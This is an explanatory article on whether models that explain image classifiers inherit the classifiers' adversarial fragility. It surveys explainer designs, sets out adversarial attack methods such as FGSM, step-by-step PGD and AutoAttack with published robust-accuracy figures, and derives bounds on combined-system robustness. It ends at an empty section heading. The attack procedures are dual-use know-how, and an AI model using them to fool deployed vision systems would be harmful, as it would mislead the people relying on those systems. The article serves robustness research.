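# Do models that explain image classifiers inherit the classifiers' adversarial fragility, and how can the inheritance be measured?

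## What is an explanation-producing model, and what does it take from the classifier?

An image classifier assigns an image to one of a fixed list of classes. It outputs a class name and some scores, but a user can't learn from these why it classified the bird in a photograph as a grebe. Researchers have therefore built *explainers* around classifiers. These are models that produce sentences, attributes, concepts or a heat map meant to account for the classifier's decision. Classifiers have a well-documented weakness. Deliberate changes to the pixels, too small for a person to notice, can make a good classifier wrong on almost every image. Most explainers take part of their input from the classifier, so they may inherit this weakness.

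Take a photograph of a painted bunting, a songbird with a blue head and a red belly. The system that Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes*, describe assigns it to the right species and predicts the attributes "red belly" and "blue head". That amounts to a justification: this is a painted bunting because it has a red belly and a blue head. The researchers then add a faint perturbation, computed to fool the classifier and nothing else. The class becomes herring gull, and the attributes become "white belly" and "white head". The new justification fits the new label nicely and is false of the bird, whose belly is still red. (It is one picture, chosen for a figure, so it is no guide to how often this happens.)

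### Basic terms

Most classifiers have two parts, an *encoder* and a *head*. The encoder turns the pixels into *features*, a list of numbers that can have several thousand entries. The head, a short final stage, turns the features into one score per class. The class with the highest score is the *predicted label*. If x is the image, E the encoder and H the head, then the features are E(x) and the scores are H(E(x)).

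The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines an *adversarial example* as a modified test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to suit the attacker. The *perturbation budget*, ε, limits how much the sample may differ from the original. In the most common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses an ε of 4/255 for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so each may change by up to four steps.

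*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered images that a model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is, strictly, the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network (Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even with a single layer), so published figures give the share still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried, which is an upper bound on the true value. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares models trained to resist attack. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, their clean accuracy ranges from 50 to 84 percent and their robust accuracy from 26 to 64 percent.

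In a *white-box* attack, the attacker fully knows the model, including its architecture and parameters. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most submit images and see the outputs. These terms describe access to a single model, but a classifier and its explainer are often two separate models. Gulshad and colleagues computed their perturbations with full access to an ordinary classifier, then fed the altered images to their attribute model. The same perturbation was therefore white-box for the classifier and, as they point out, black-box for the attribute model. A *classifier-only attack* uses a perturbation computed to fool the classifier, without regard to the explainer. A *direct attack* uses one computed through the whole system to break the explanation itself.

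### Three routes to the explanation

Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x. The explainer may take in the classifier's features, which are now E(x + δ), or the predicted label, which may now be wrong. Or it may use a separate encoder to compute its own features from the altered pixels.

A successful classifier-only attack always changes the label. It also always changes the features, since the head is a fixed function and would return the old label for the old features. The attack may not affect the explainer's own view of the image, because the explainer's encoder differs from the one attacked and the perturbation may not *transfer*, that is, work on a second model too. Even when a change reaches the explainer, it may not damage the explanation, since the features may move in a direction that strongly affects the head's output but hardly affects the explainer's.

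### Sentences from features and label

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, trained a model to justify bird identifications in sentences. For a western grebe, it lists "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak, and a red eye". The training data are 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species (the Caltech-UCSD Birds set, or CUB), each with five sentences that people wrote to describe the bird, not to explain a classification.

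The classifier identifies bird species with 84 percent accuracy. The explainer receives the 8,192 features from the classifier's penultimate layer, along with the predicted species. Two stacked LSTMs (networks that process a sequence one step at a time) then generate the explanation. At each step, the lower LSTM takes in the previous word, and the upper one combines the result with the image features and a vector for the species, then outputs a probability for every possible next word.

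Training uses two losses. The *relevance loss* is low when the model gives high probability to each next word of the human sentence, given the words so far, the image I and the class C:

$$L_R = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{0:t}, I, C)$$

where N is the number of examples in a batch. (The printed formula lacks the minus sign, which a quantity to be minimised needs.) A sentence like "this is a white bird with grey wings" can do well on this loss and still fit many species. Hence the *discriminative loss*. The model samples a whole sentence w̃, a separate sentence classifier guesses the species from the words alone, and the reward is the probability it gives to the right one, R_D(w̃) = p(C | w̃). Sampling words has no usable gradient, so Hendricks and colleagues apply REINFORCE, a rule from reinforcement learning that raises the probability of each sampled sentence in proportion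 to its reward. The full objective is to minimise L_R − λE[R_D], where λ sets the weight of the reward. The sentence classifier is right about only 22 percent of unseen human sentences, which turned out to be enough to train on.

The discriminative loss is the main concern under attack, because it trains the explainer to write sentences from which a reader could recover the class C, and at test time C is whatever the classifier predicted. Hendricks and colleagues isolated the label's effect in a small check by keeping the photograph and swapping in a wrong species. With "painted bunting" as the label, the sentences for a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole both mentioned colours that the birds do not have. For the oriole the colours were red and yellow, fairly close to its real yellow-orange, so the image features still had some influence. The check covered only three photographs and reported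 no counts, but it shows that the label can corrupt a sentence even when the features are clean.

Their ablations roughly show how much each input contributes. The outputs were scored with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human sentences and gives extra weight to rare phrases. A model with only the label scored 43.8, a model with only the features scored 42.0, and the full model scored 56.7. A version that kept the discriminative loss but never received the label scored 51.9. A designer could therefore remove the label input and lose about five points, although the two bird watchers who judged the output ranked that version last of five.

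### One encoder for answer and explanation

Hendricks and colleagues, like many of their successors, keep the classifier and explainer separate. Sammani, Mukherjee and Deligiannis (2022) object in *NLX-GPT* that this disconnects the explanation from the reasoning behind the answer, so they merge the classifier and explainer into one model. They use the image encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and keep it frozen, meaning its parameters don't change during training. A distilled (smaller) version of the language model GPT-2 takes the image features and a question, and writes the answer and explanation as one text. It is trained to predict the next word across that whole text. Asked what animal is in a picture, the model might answer "giraffe" and cite a long neck and black spots as the reason.

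Each word in such a sequence depends on the words before it, so the explanation depends on the answer. If perturbed features lead the model to write "zebra", the explanation continues from "zebra", and its only information about the image is the same perturbed features. The error can reach the explanation by both the feature route and the label route, and the system has no second encoder whose output could contradict it. The models do produce real explanations, though mostly of answers to questions about an image. One of the four tasks that Sammani and colleagues use, activity recognition, comes close to plain classification.

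NLX-GPT can also explain another model's answer if the user appends that answer to the question. It then receives the other model's label but none of its features, and uses CLIP for its own view of the image. An attack on the other model alone would therefore pair a wrong label with CLIP features that may be intact, which is the same conflict that Hendricks and colleagues set up by hand.

### The classifier's hidden state

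*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) argues that separate generative models that imitate a classifier tend to give plausible reasons that have little to do with the classifier's own. Its explainer therefore takes its input from inside the frozen classifier. The encoder computes a hidden state c (the features, which are the numbers that the head receives), and a small network projects c into the space of GPT-2's word vectors. The result replaces the marker that opens a text, and GPT-2 writes the explanation from there. At test time the explainer gets no label or image and uses no second encoder.

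Much of the training serves to make the text follow the classifier. An extra module condenses GPT-2's word scores into a vector the size of c and passes it to a copy of the classifier's head. Four terms then add up to the loss:

- a next-word loss on reference explanations;
- a penalty for any gap between the class probabilities of the copy and those of the original head;
- an *interchange intervention* loss, for which the trainers take the activations that one input produces, paste them over a random 20 percent of the neurons in both heads while a second input runs through, and penalise any difference between the two outcomes;
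- a penalty for any gap between the weights of the two heads.

The explainer learns from reference explanations only on training examples that the classifier gets right. On the others, it learns only to mimic the classifier's wrong prediction.

If CAuSE works as intended, it should inherit the classifier's errors. In one of the paper's examples, the dataset labels a meme as not offensive, the classifier labels it as offensive, and CAuSE's text reads "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes". The meme had not been attacked, but the mechanism does not distinguish an ordinary error from one caused by an attack. An attack can reach the explanation only through the classifier's features, and it must change those features to change the label. It is less certain how closely the text follows the classifier. Agreement between explainer and classifier (F1, on a scale to 100) was 95.3 for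 a CLIP-based classifier on image-and-sentence pairs and 61.2 for a classifier built from Qwen-VL on visual questions. All four classifiers tested take image and text together, so the evidence on pure image classifiers is indirect.

### Influential neurons, put into words

Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, need no human-written explanations to train on. They assemble the text from parts:

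1. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a standard attribution method, works backward from the prediction and gives each neuron a share of the credit. The ten neurons with the highest shares go forward.
2. MILAN, an existing annotation tool, supplies a phrase for each neuron, such as "gushes of water", by captioning the training images that excite the neuron most.
3. The program lays a 3 × 3 grid over each neuron's activation map and notes the cells where activation exceeds half of its maximum.
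4. GPT-4 turns the class name, the phrases and the positions into a paragraph.

For a photograph of a lakeside, the paragraph lists water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, and walkways at the bottom left.

A perturbation can change which ten neurons make the list and where in the image they appear to fire, but it cannot change the phrases, because MILAN derives those from training images. Changed features alter the list and the locations directly. A changed label also alters them, because LRP then assigns credit for a different class, and it gives GPT-4 the wrong class name. GPT-4 never receives the image, so it cannot check the list against it.

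The list is not very stable even without an attacker. When Wojciechowski and colleagues reran the pipeline on images with parts covered, on average 78 percent of the listed neurons changed. With 5 percent random noise, the BLEU score between the old and new texts (a measure of shared word sequences) was 41.3. With 20 percent noise it was 30.9, close to the 26.0 between texts for different classes. At 20 percent noise the predicted class also changed in 81 percent of cases, which may explain much of the change in the text.

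Two more recent systems choose from ready-made phrases. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) introduces TEXTER, which synthesises an image that strongly excites the most influential neurons and picks the phrases closest to it in CLIP's feature space. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) introduces FaithTrace, which ranks each phrase by how fast the class score rises when the features move toward it. Both systems draw on a bank of candidate phrases made for each image. In TEXTER, a language model writes 100 of them from the class name alone, and a vision-language model writes 30 from the image and the class name. All three routes are therefore open, but the explainer's own view of the image has the least influence. If the label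 is wrong, 100 of TEXTER's 130 candidates describe the wrong class, whatever the image shows.

### Attributes and concepts

A model can predict attributes ("blue head") and concepts ("bone spur") alongside the classifier's decision, or predict them first and base the decision on them. Gulshad and colleagues predict attributes alongside the decision. They take features θ(x) from a ResNet-152, a standard deep network, and learn a matrix W such that θ(x)ᵀW is a vector of attribute scores, 312 of them for CUB. Training raises the match θ(x)ᵀWφ(y) for the correct class y, where φ(y) is a hand-annotated attribute list for that class, and lowers it for the other classes. The class whose list is nearest to the predicted scores becomes a second label, separate from the ordinary classifier's. The ordinary classifier's label isn't used to predict the attributes, so the perturbation in the bunting example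 must have reached them through the features. A separate object detector, Faster R-CNN, then searches the image for the predicted attributes and draws boxes around the ones it finds. The displayed explanation therefore also depends on the detector's separate analysis of the image, and a predicted "white belly" that the detector doesn't find gets no box.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes models of the form f(g(x)), where g maps the image to concept scores and f predicts the class from those scores alone. For bird classification, g is an Inception-v3 network with 112 attribute outputs and f is a single linear layer. The constraint raises the error on this task from 17.5 percent for a standard model to between 20 and 24 percent, depending on the training method.

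The label cannot influence the concepts here, because the model predicts the concepts first. A fooled bottleneck can still display the right concepts, though. Koh and colleagues train the model in three ways. In the *independent* version, f learns from the true yes-or-no concepts. In the *sequential* version, f learns from g's predictions, and in the *joint* version, f and g learn together. In the last two versions, f works on the raw concept scores. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a perturbation moves each of the 112 scores by 0.1 in the harmful direction, and that each score has a weight of 0.5 in the margin between two species. The margin moves by 112 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5.6, which could well change the predicted species. But a concept whose score drops from 2 to 1.9 only goes from 88 percent probable to 87 percent, so the list shown to the user looks the same as before.

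The CUB labels could also have the opposite effect. Koh and colleagues assign concepts by majority vote within a species, so every crow is labeled black-winged if most crows are. A network trained on such labels may learn a species' attributes as a group, and a perturbation toward another species might then make the network predict all of that species' attributes.

In the table, "open" means only that a perturbation can arrive by that route.

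| Kind of explainer | Classifier's features | Predicted label | Explainer's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence from features and label (Hendricks and colleagues) | open | open | none |
| One encoder for answer and explanation (Sammani and colleagues) | open | open, through the words of the answer | none |
| The same model, explaining another model's answer | closed | open | open |
| Hidden state (Bandyopadhyay and colleagues) | open | closed | none |
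| Described neurons (Wojciechowski and colleagues) | open | open | none |
| Phrases from a bank (TEXTER, FaithTrace) | open | open | open |
| Attributes beside the decision (Gulshad and colleagues) | open | closed | only for the boxes |
| Concept bottleneck (Koh and colleagues) | open | closed | none |

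## How can a classifier fall from 70 percent accuracy to below 1 percent?

Each of these routes starts with a perturbation that people can hardly see and that still changes the classifier's output. It may seem odd that such perturbations exist, since good classifiers cope with a fair amount of ordinary noise. Most of the answer is that an image contains a very large number of values, and the attacker gets to choose a direction for each one. (The experiments in this section concern classification only, so none of the accuracies below measures an explanation.)

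### A linear example

Suppose a classifier separates grebes from gulls by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the products. A positive total means "grebe". A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528 inputs. Let the inputs run from 0 to 1, let the weights have a mean absolute value of 0.001, and take a photograph of a grebe that scores 2. (The weights and the score are invented.)

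With ε = 4/255, or about 0.0157, the attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. All 150,528 changes then push the score down, and the total shift is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \frac{4}{255}\times 150{,}528\times 0.001 \approx 2.4$$

The score drops from 2 to about −0.4, and the classifier answers "gull".

Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each input. The changes are just as large, but they mostly cancel. The typical shift (one standard deviation) is

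$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2} \approx \frac{4}{255}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.006$$

if all the weights are equally large, and somewhat more if they vary. To overturn a score of 2, the noise would have to land more than 300 standard deviations from its mean, so in practice it never does.

The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number, so large images are easier to attack. The aligned shift also depends on the budget. At 3/255 it is about 1.8, which is too small to change the grebe's label.

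A deep network isn't linear overall, but over very short distances it may be close enough to linear for this explanation to apply. Nur and Sadat (2024), in *Impact of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Model Explainability*, trace the explanation to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that linearity makes networks vulnerable. The earlier view had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting.

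### Projected gradient descent

An attacker can't read off one weight per pixel from a network, so they use the *gradient* of the loss, which measures how fast the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Training uses gradients of the same loss to adjust the network's parameters and lower the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

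The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. In the linear example this is the best possible attack, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step may not raise the loss much.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use it as follows:

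1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Run the image through the classifier and compute the loss for the correct class.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
5. Clip the result. Any value that is now more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the budget, and any value outside the valid pixel range goes back inside it.
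6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

As a formula, with L for the loss, θ for the network's parameters, y for the correct class and Π for the clipping:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

With ε = 4 and α = 1, a pixel value that starts at 120 on the 0–255 scale rises to 124 after four rounds of positive gradient and stays there if the gradient is positive for two more. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 123. Each round uses only the sign of the gradient, so a pixel with little influence moves as far as one with a lot. This makes sense because the budget limits each value separately, so changing one pixel less doesn't allow another to change more.

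PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few small images and found that the peaks it reached were far apart but almost equally high. They conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do significantly better than PGD, but allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

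### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Published robust accuracies are upper bounds because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The weaker the attack, the more flattering the figure.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, retested 49 classifiers that other researchers had built to withstand attack. For all but one, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and 30 points for eight.

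They trace much of this to two weaknesses of ordinary PGD. One is the fixed step size, which can leave the attack stuck on a plateau however many rounds it runs. The other is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a three-class classifier gives scores of 10, 8 and 5, the highest for the correct class. That class then has a probability of about 0.88, and the loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the classifier's decisions unchanged, but the probability is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the classifier looks robust.

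Croce and Hein therefore also use a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The *difference of logits ratio* (logits are the raw scores) is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. In the example it equals −(10 − 8)/(10 − 5) = −0.4, before and after the multiplication. It becomes positive only when the label changes.

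Their test suite, *AutoAttack*, combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of 2ε, halves them when progress stalls, and then resumes from the best point found so far.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again with nine target classes.
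- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It searches at random, with up to 5,000 queries to the classifier.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Using several attacks helps because different defences defeat different attacks. One classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a clean accuracy of 93.52 percent. The first attack alone reduced this only to 89.48 percent, which would have made the classifier look almost fully robust. Square Attack reduced it to 35.82 percent, and each of the other two attacks reduced it to 0.00 percent. On another CIFAR-10 classifier, FAB did not lower the accuracy, while Square Attack cut it from 79.28 to 20.44 percent.

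Researchers still regularly use AutoAttack, for example in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), but it can also be too weak. The RobustBench leaderboard lists a CIFAR-10 model with 75.28 percent accuracy under AutoAttack and 73.10 percent under an attack adapted to the model's design, a small correction compared with the ones above.

### The documented collapse

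Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) report the full drop in accuracy on ImageNet in *Robust CLIP*. They use the original CLIP encoder (ViT-L/14) as a *zero-shot* classifier, that is, without training it on the classes it has to predict. They turn each class name into phrases such as "a photo of a grebe", and CLIP's text encoder converts the phrases into one vector per class. The classifier predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's features.

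Accuracy is 74.9 percent on clean images and 0.0 percent under attack, at both ε = 2/255 and ε = 4/255. The attacks are the first two from AutoAttack, run for 100 rounds each, under the usual limit on the change to each pixel (the *ℓ∞ norm*). Schlarmann and colleagues describe perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and say that an attentive user could notice 4/255. Across 13 other datasets, average accuracy falls from 73.1 percent to 0.0 percent at both values of ε.

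The class vectors stay fixed during the attack, so the attack works entirely by changing the image's CLIP features. NLX-GPT and TEXTER also rely on CLIP, but the result doesn't show whether an attack that changes the label would also make their explanations fail.

The same thing happens to conventionally trained classifiers. Croce and colleagues list a standard WideResNet-28-10 with 94.78 percent clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.00 percent under AutoAttack at 8/255.

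Other experiments on ordinary classifiers found smaller drops. Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, attacked a ResNet-101 with repeated signed steps. Nur and Sadat tried both single-step and repeated-step attacks on a selection of ImageNet photographs that excluded pictures with several objects. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, applied a single-step attack to 150 chest X-rays.

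| Experiment | Classifier | Attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | two forms of Auto-PGD, 100 rounds each, ε = 2/255 | 74.9 | 0.0 |
| Stock and Cisse | ResNet-101 | at most 10 signed steps of 0.001 | 77.31 | 7.96 |
| Nur and Sadat | EfficientNetV2B0 | repeated signed steps | 89.94 | 45.50 |
| Nur and Sadat | EfficientNetV2B0 | one signed step | 89.94 | 58.73 |
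| Gabriel and Yusuf | DenseNet121 | one signed step, ε = 0.021 | 89.3 | 62.0 |

The difference in attacks probably explains a good part of the accuracy gap between DenseNet121 and CLIP, though the models, images and budgets also differ. The gap therefore doesn't show that DenseNet121 is much more robust. When Gabriel and Yusuf raised the budget for the X-ray attack from 0.021 to 0.043, measured accuracy rose from 62 to 64 percent. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because every perturbation allowed at 0.021 is also allowed at 0.043. The single-step attack must therefore have missed adversarial examples within the larger budget.

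At their largest budget, 0.3, accuracy was 34.7 percent, about what guessing among three classes would give. A strong attack pushes accuracy well below chance because it steers the classifier toward wrong answers rather than making its answers random. PCAM, one of the datasets in *Robust CLIP*, has only two classes of tissue image. CLIP classifies 52.0 percent of the clean images correctly, barely above chance, and 0.0 percent of the attacked ones.

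### A worst case for each image

The zero in the CLIP result means that, for practically every image, the attacks found at least one altered version within the budget that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier may still get most altered versions within the budget right, as in the linear example, where one particular pattern of signs flips the label but random patterns don't. The attacker also has full access to the model and computes a new perturbation for each image.

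Performance on ordinary disturbances is a separate matter. The standard WideResNet that scores 0.00 percent under AutoAttack still gets 74.4 percent right when Croce and colleagues cover the images in simulated fog at the highest severity. Three models trained to resist attack, with robust accuracies between 49 and 60 percent, manage only 22.0 to 38.8 percent in the same fog. (Fog is an unfavourable case for them. Averaged over many kinds of corruption, such training does help.)

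Most of these attacks are also *untargeted*, so any wrong label counts as a success, even that of a closely related dog breed. Some of the "wrong" labels are defensible. Stock and Cisse showed crowd workers attacked images with their predicted labels, and accepted a label if at least four out of five workers found it relevant. This lowered the error rate from 92.04 to 76.78 percent. In one example, the attack changes the label from "jeep" to "ambulance", and the vehicle does have a red cross on it. An explanation that cited the red cross would be true of the picture, despite the changed label.

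Two attacks can also produce the same robust accuracy but different features. FAB stops at or very near the boundary between two classes, while PGD on the cross-entropy loss keeps changing the image until it runs out of iterations. An explainer that takes the features as input could well react more strongly to the PGD images, so the results of a test of explanations need to be reported with both the attack and the classifier's accuracy under it.

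### How robust are the best ImageNet classifiers?

The main defence is *adversarial training*, which builds the attack into the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

For each batch of training images, PGD approximately solves the inner maximization, which is the attacker's problem. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed images. This method, adversarial training, has held up better than most alternatives. When Croce and Hein retested Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, its accuracy under attack fell only three points, from the reported 47.04 percent to 44.04 percent.

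On ImageNet, Croce and Hein measured 27.6 percent accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 for an adversarially trained model with a clean accuracy of 63.4 percent. Six years later, the best model in *VanillaBench* reaches 64 percent under attack, a large improvement, but it still gets more than a third of the images wrong. Versions of CLIP adversarially fine-tuned at 4/255 reach 33 to 44 percent under attacks of the same size.

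Classifiers also lose accuracy under attack when the images are smaller. In an April 2026 copy of RobustBench, the top CIFAR-10 entry classifies 93.68 percent of images correctly without an attack and 73.71 percent under attack at 8/255. The top entry for CIFAR-100, which has the same image size but 100 classes, falls from 75.22 percent to 42.66 percent.

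## Is a combined system only as robust as its weakest component?

If the class and the explanation must both be right, a classifier combined with an explainer is at most as robust as its weakest component. If only the explanation has to be right, this limit does not always hold. An example with just two features is enough to show that an explainer can be more robust than the classifier it is built on.

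Let ŷ(x) be the predicted label and G the explainer. The explanation of an attacked image is then

$$G\big(E(x+\delta),\ \hat{y}(x+\delta),\ x+\delta\big)$$

The perturbation δ appears three times, once for each route. The classifier's robust accuracy does not measure how strongly G reacts to each of its three inputs, because that is a property of G.

### When the class and the explanation must both be right

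Count an image as a survivor if the class and the explanation are both right under every perturbation within the budget. This is the case exactly when the class is right under every perturbation and the explanation is too. The survivors are therefore the images that both components get right throughout, and there can't be more of them than the weaker component gets right on its own. With r for robust accuracy,

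$$\max(0,\ r_{\text{class}}+r_{\text{expl}}-1)\ \le\ r_{\text{both}}\ \le\ \min(r_{\text{class}},\ r_{\text{expl}})$$

A combined system can be much less robust than its weakest component. Suppose the robust accuracy is 60 percent for the class and 70 percent for the explanation. Out of 100 images, the classifier fails on 40 and the explainer fails on 30. If the explainer's 30 failures are all among the classifier's 40, both are correct on 60 images. If the failures don't overlap, both are correct on only 30. If the failures are statistically independent, both are correct on 42.

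Measured robust accuracies are upper bounds on the true ones, because a stronger attack could lower them. The ceiling of 60 percent would still hold if someone found such an attack, but the floor of 30 percent would no longer be guaranteed.

The result also changes if the attacker has to break both outputs with one perturbation, for instance because a user would notice a correct explanation next to a wrong class. The system then withstands the attack on every image that the explainer gets right under all allowed perturbations, which is at least 70 percent of images. The share could be 100 percent if no perturbation that fools the classifier also breaks the explanation.

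A weaker requirement is that the predicted class be consistent with the explanation. Dankworth (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposes attacks on rules such as "red and octagonal implies stop sign". An attack succeeds if the network still predicts red and octagonal but no longer predicts a stop sign. Dankworth reports that retraining on such attacks keeps the robustness gains of ordinary adversarial retraining and removes semantic biases more effectively. But a perturbation that changes the predicted colour, shape and class together can still satisfy the rule, even if all three predictions are now false.

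### When only the explanation has to be right

Suppose the encoder produces two features, a and b, which both equal 1 for a photograph, and the attacker can move each of them by up to 1.5. The classifier is right as long as a is above 0. To fool it, the attacker lowers a to −0.5 and doesn't change b, because b has no effect on the predicted class.

Now take four possible explainers. Each gives a true explanation as long as the features pass a test.

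| Explanation is true if | Value before the attack | After the classifier-only attack | After the worst direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > 0 | 1 | −0.5, fails | −0.5, fails |
| a + 2b > 0 | 3 | 1.5, survives | −1.5, fails |
| a > 0.9 | 1 | −0.5, fails | −0.5, fails |
| b > −1 | 1 | 1, survives | −0.5, survives |

The explainer that depends on a > 0 fails together with the classifier. The one that depends on a + 2b withstands the classifier-only attack but fails under a direct attack, which lowers both features. The a > 0.9 explainer is more fragile than the classifier, since lowering a by 0.2 makes the explanation false without changing the predicted class. The b > −1 explainer withstands every attack within the budget, although it shares its encoder with the classifier, which fails.

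In a real network, the attacker changes pixels, and a perturbation computed to lower a will usually shift b as well. If a falls to −0.5, the explainer's score, a + 2b, stays positive only if b falls by less than 0.75. If the attack stops at the decision boundary, with a just below 0, b can fall by almost 1. Whether the explainer inherits the classifier's error therefore depends partly on how much the attack unintentionally changes b.

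An explainer that receives only the label, such as a table with one description per species, is a simpler case. Its output can change only if the label does, so if the descriptions are true of their species, the explanation is right whenever the class is. If the label changes, the explanation becomes false unless the new description also fits the bird.

### When two images have the same features

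Suppose an attacker can perturb photographs of a grebe and a gull so that the encoder produces the same features for both. An explainer whose only input is those features must then give both birds the same explanation. If no acceptable explanation is true of both, the explanation is wrong for at least one of them. Giving the explainer the predicted label as well doesn't help, because the classifier computes the label from the same features.

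This limits the robust accuracy of any explainer, however well it is trained. If 80 percent of the test images fall into separate pairs that an attacker can merge in this way, the explainer gets at least one image in each pair wrong, so its robust accuracy is at most 60 percent. Only explanations vague enough to be true of both images, such as "it is a bird," avoid this limit. A second encoder can raise the limit, since the attacker would have to merge both sets of features with the same perturbations.

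Fooling a classifier takes much less than this. The attack in the two-feature example produces the features (−0.5, 1), while a real gull might have (−0.5, −1). The classifier assigns both to the same class, but they differ in b, and an explainer can use that difference. CLIP's collapse under attack therefore doesn't show that the attacked features have lost the information an explanation needs.

The same reasoning applies inside an encoder, where later layers can only use what earlier layers pass on. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) adversarially trained different combinations of modules in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and kept the rest fixed. Robust classification depended on whether the initial modules were adversarially trained, and no particular combination of early and late modules stood out.

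### What a Lipschitz bound adds

Exactly equal features are an extreme case. For features that only move closer together, the standard tool is a *Lipschitz bound*, a cap on how far an output can move per unit of movement in the input. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v. When an explainer takes only the features, its constant and the encoder's multiply:

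$$\|G(E(x+\delta))-G(E(x))\|\ \le\ L_G\,L_E\,\|\delta\|$$

An explanation that depends on a score m above its threshold is safe as long as the right-hand side is smaller than m. *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) combines upper bounds in a similar way for systems in which several networks feed a logical model. It bounds how far a perturbation of limited size can move each network's output probability, then uses those bounds to limit how far the final probability can shift.

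A bound of this kind limits the damage but doesn't predict it. Take the two-feature example again, and measure movement by the largest change in either feature. The score a has a constant of 1, and a + 2b has a constant of 3. Dividing each margin by its constant gives the distance within which the explanation is certainly safe:

- 1/1 = 1 for a > 0
- 3/3 = 1 for a + 2b > 0
- 0.1/1 = 0.1 for a > 0.9
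- 2/1 = 2 for b > −1

The attacker can move each feature by 1.5, so only the b > −1 explainer is guaranteed to be safe. The bound gives the a > 0 and a + 2b > 0 explainers the same safe distance, but the classifier-only attack breaks one and not the other. A small constant doesn't guarantee robustness either. The a > 0.9 explainer has a constant of 1 but fails under a much smaller change than the a + 2b > 0 explainer, whose constant is 3.

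Multiplying the constants can also overstate the combined system's fragility. Suppose an encoder multiplies one input by 10 and leaves a second unchanged, and the explainer ignores the first and multiplies the second by 10. Each component has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the combined system's constant is only 10 because the two components amplify different inputs.

Generated sentences are harder still to cover with a guarantee. A Lipschitz bound can cap the change in each word's probability, but when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny change can switch which one the model outputs, and every later word may then differ.

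### Neural probabilistic circuits

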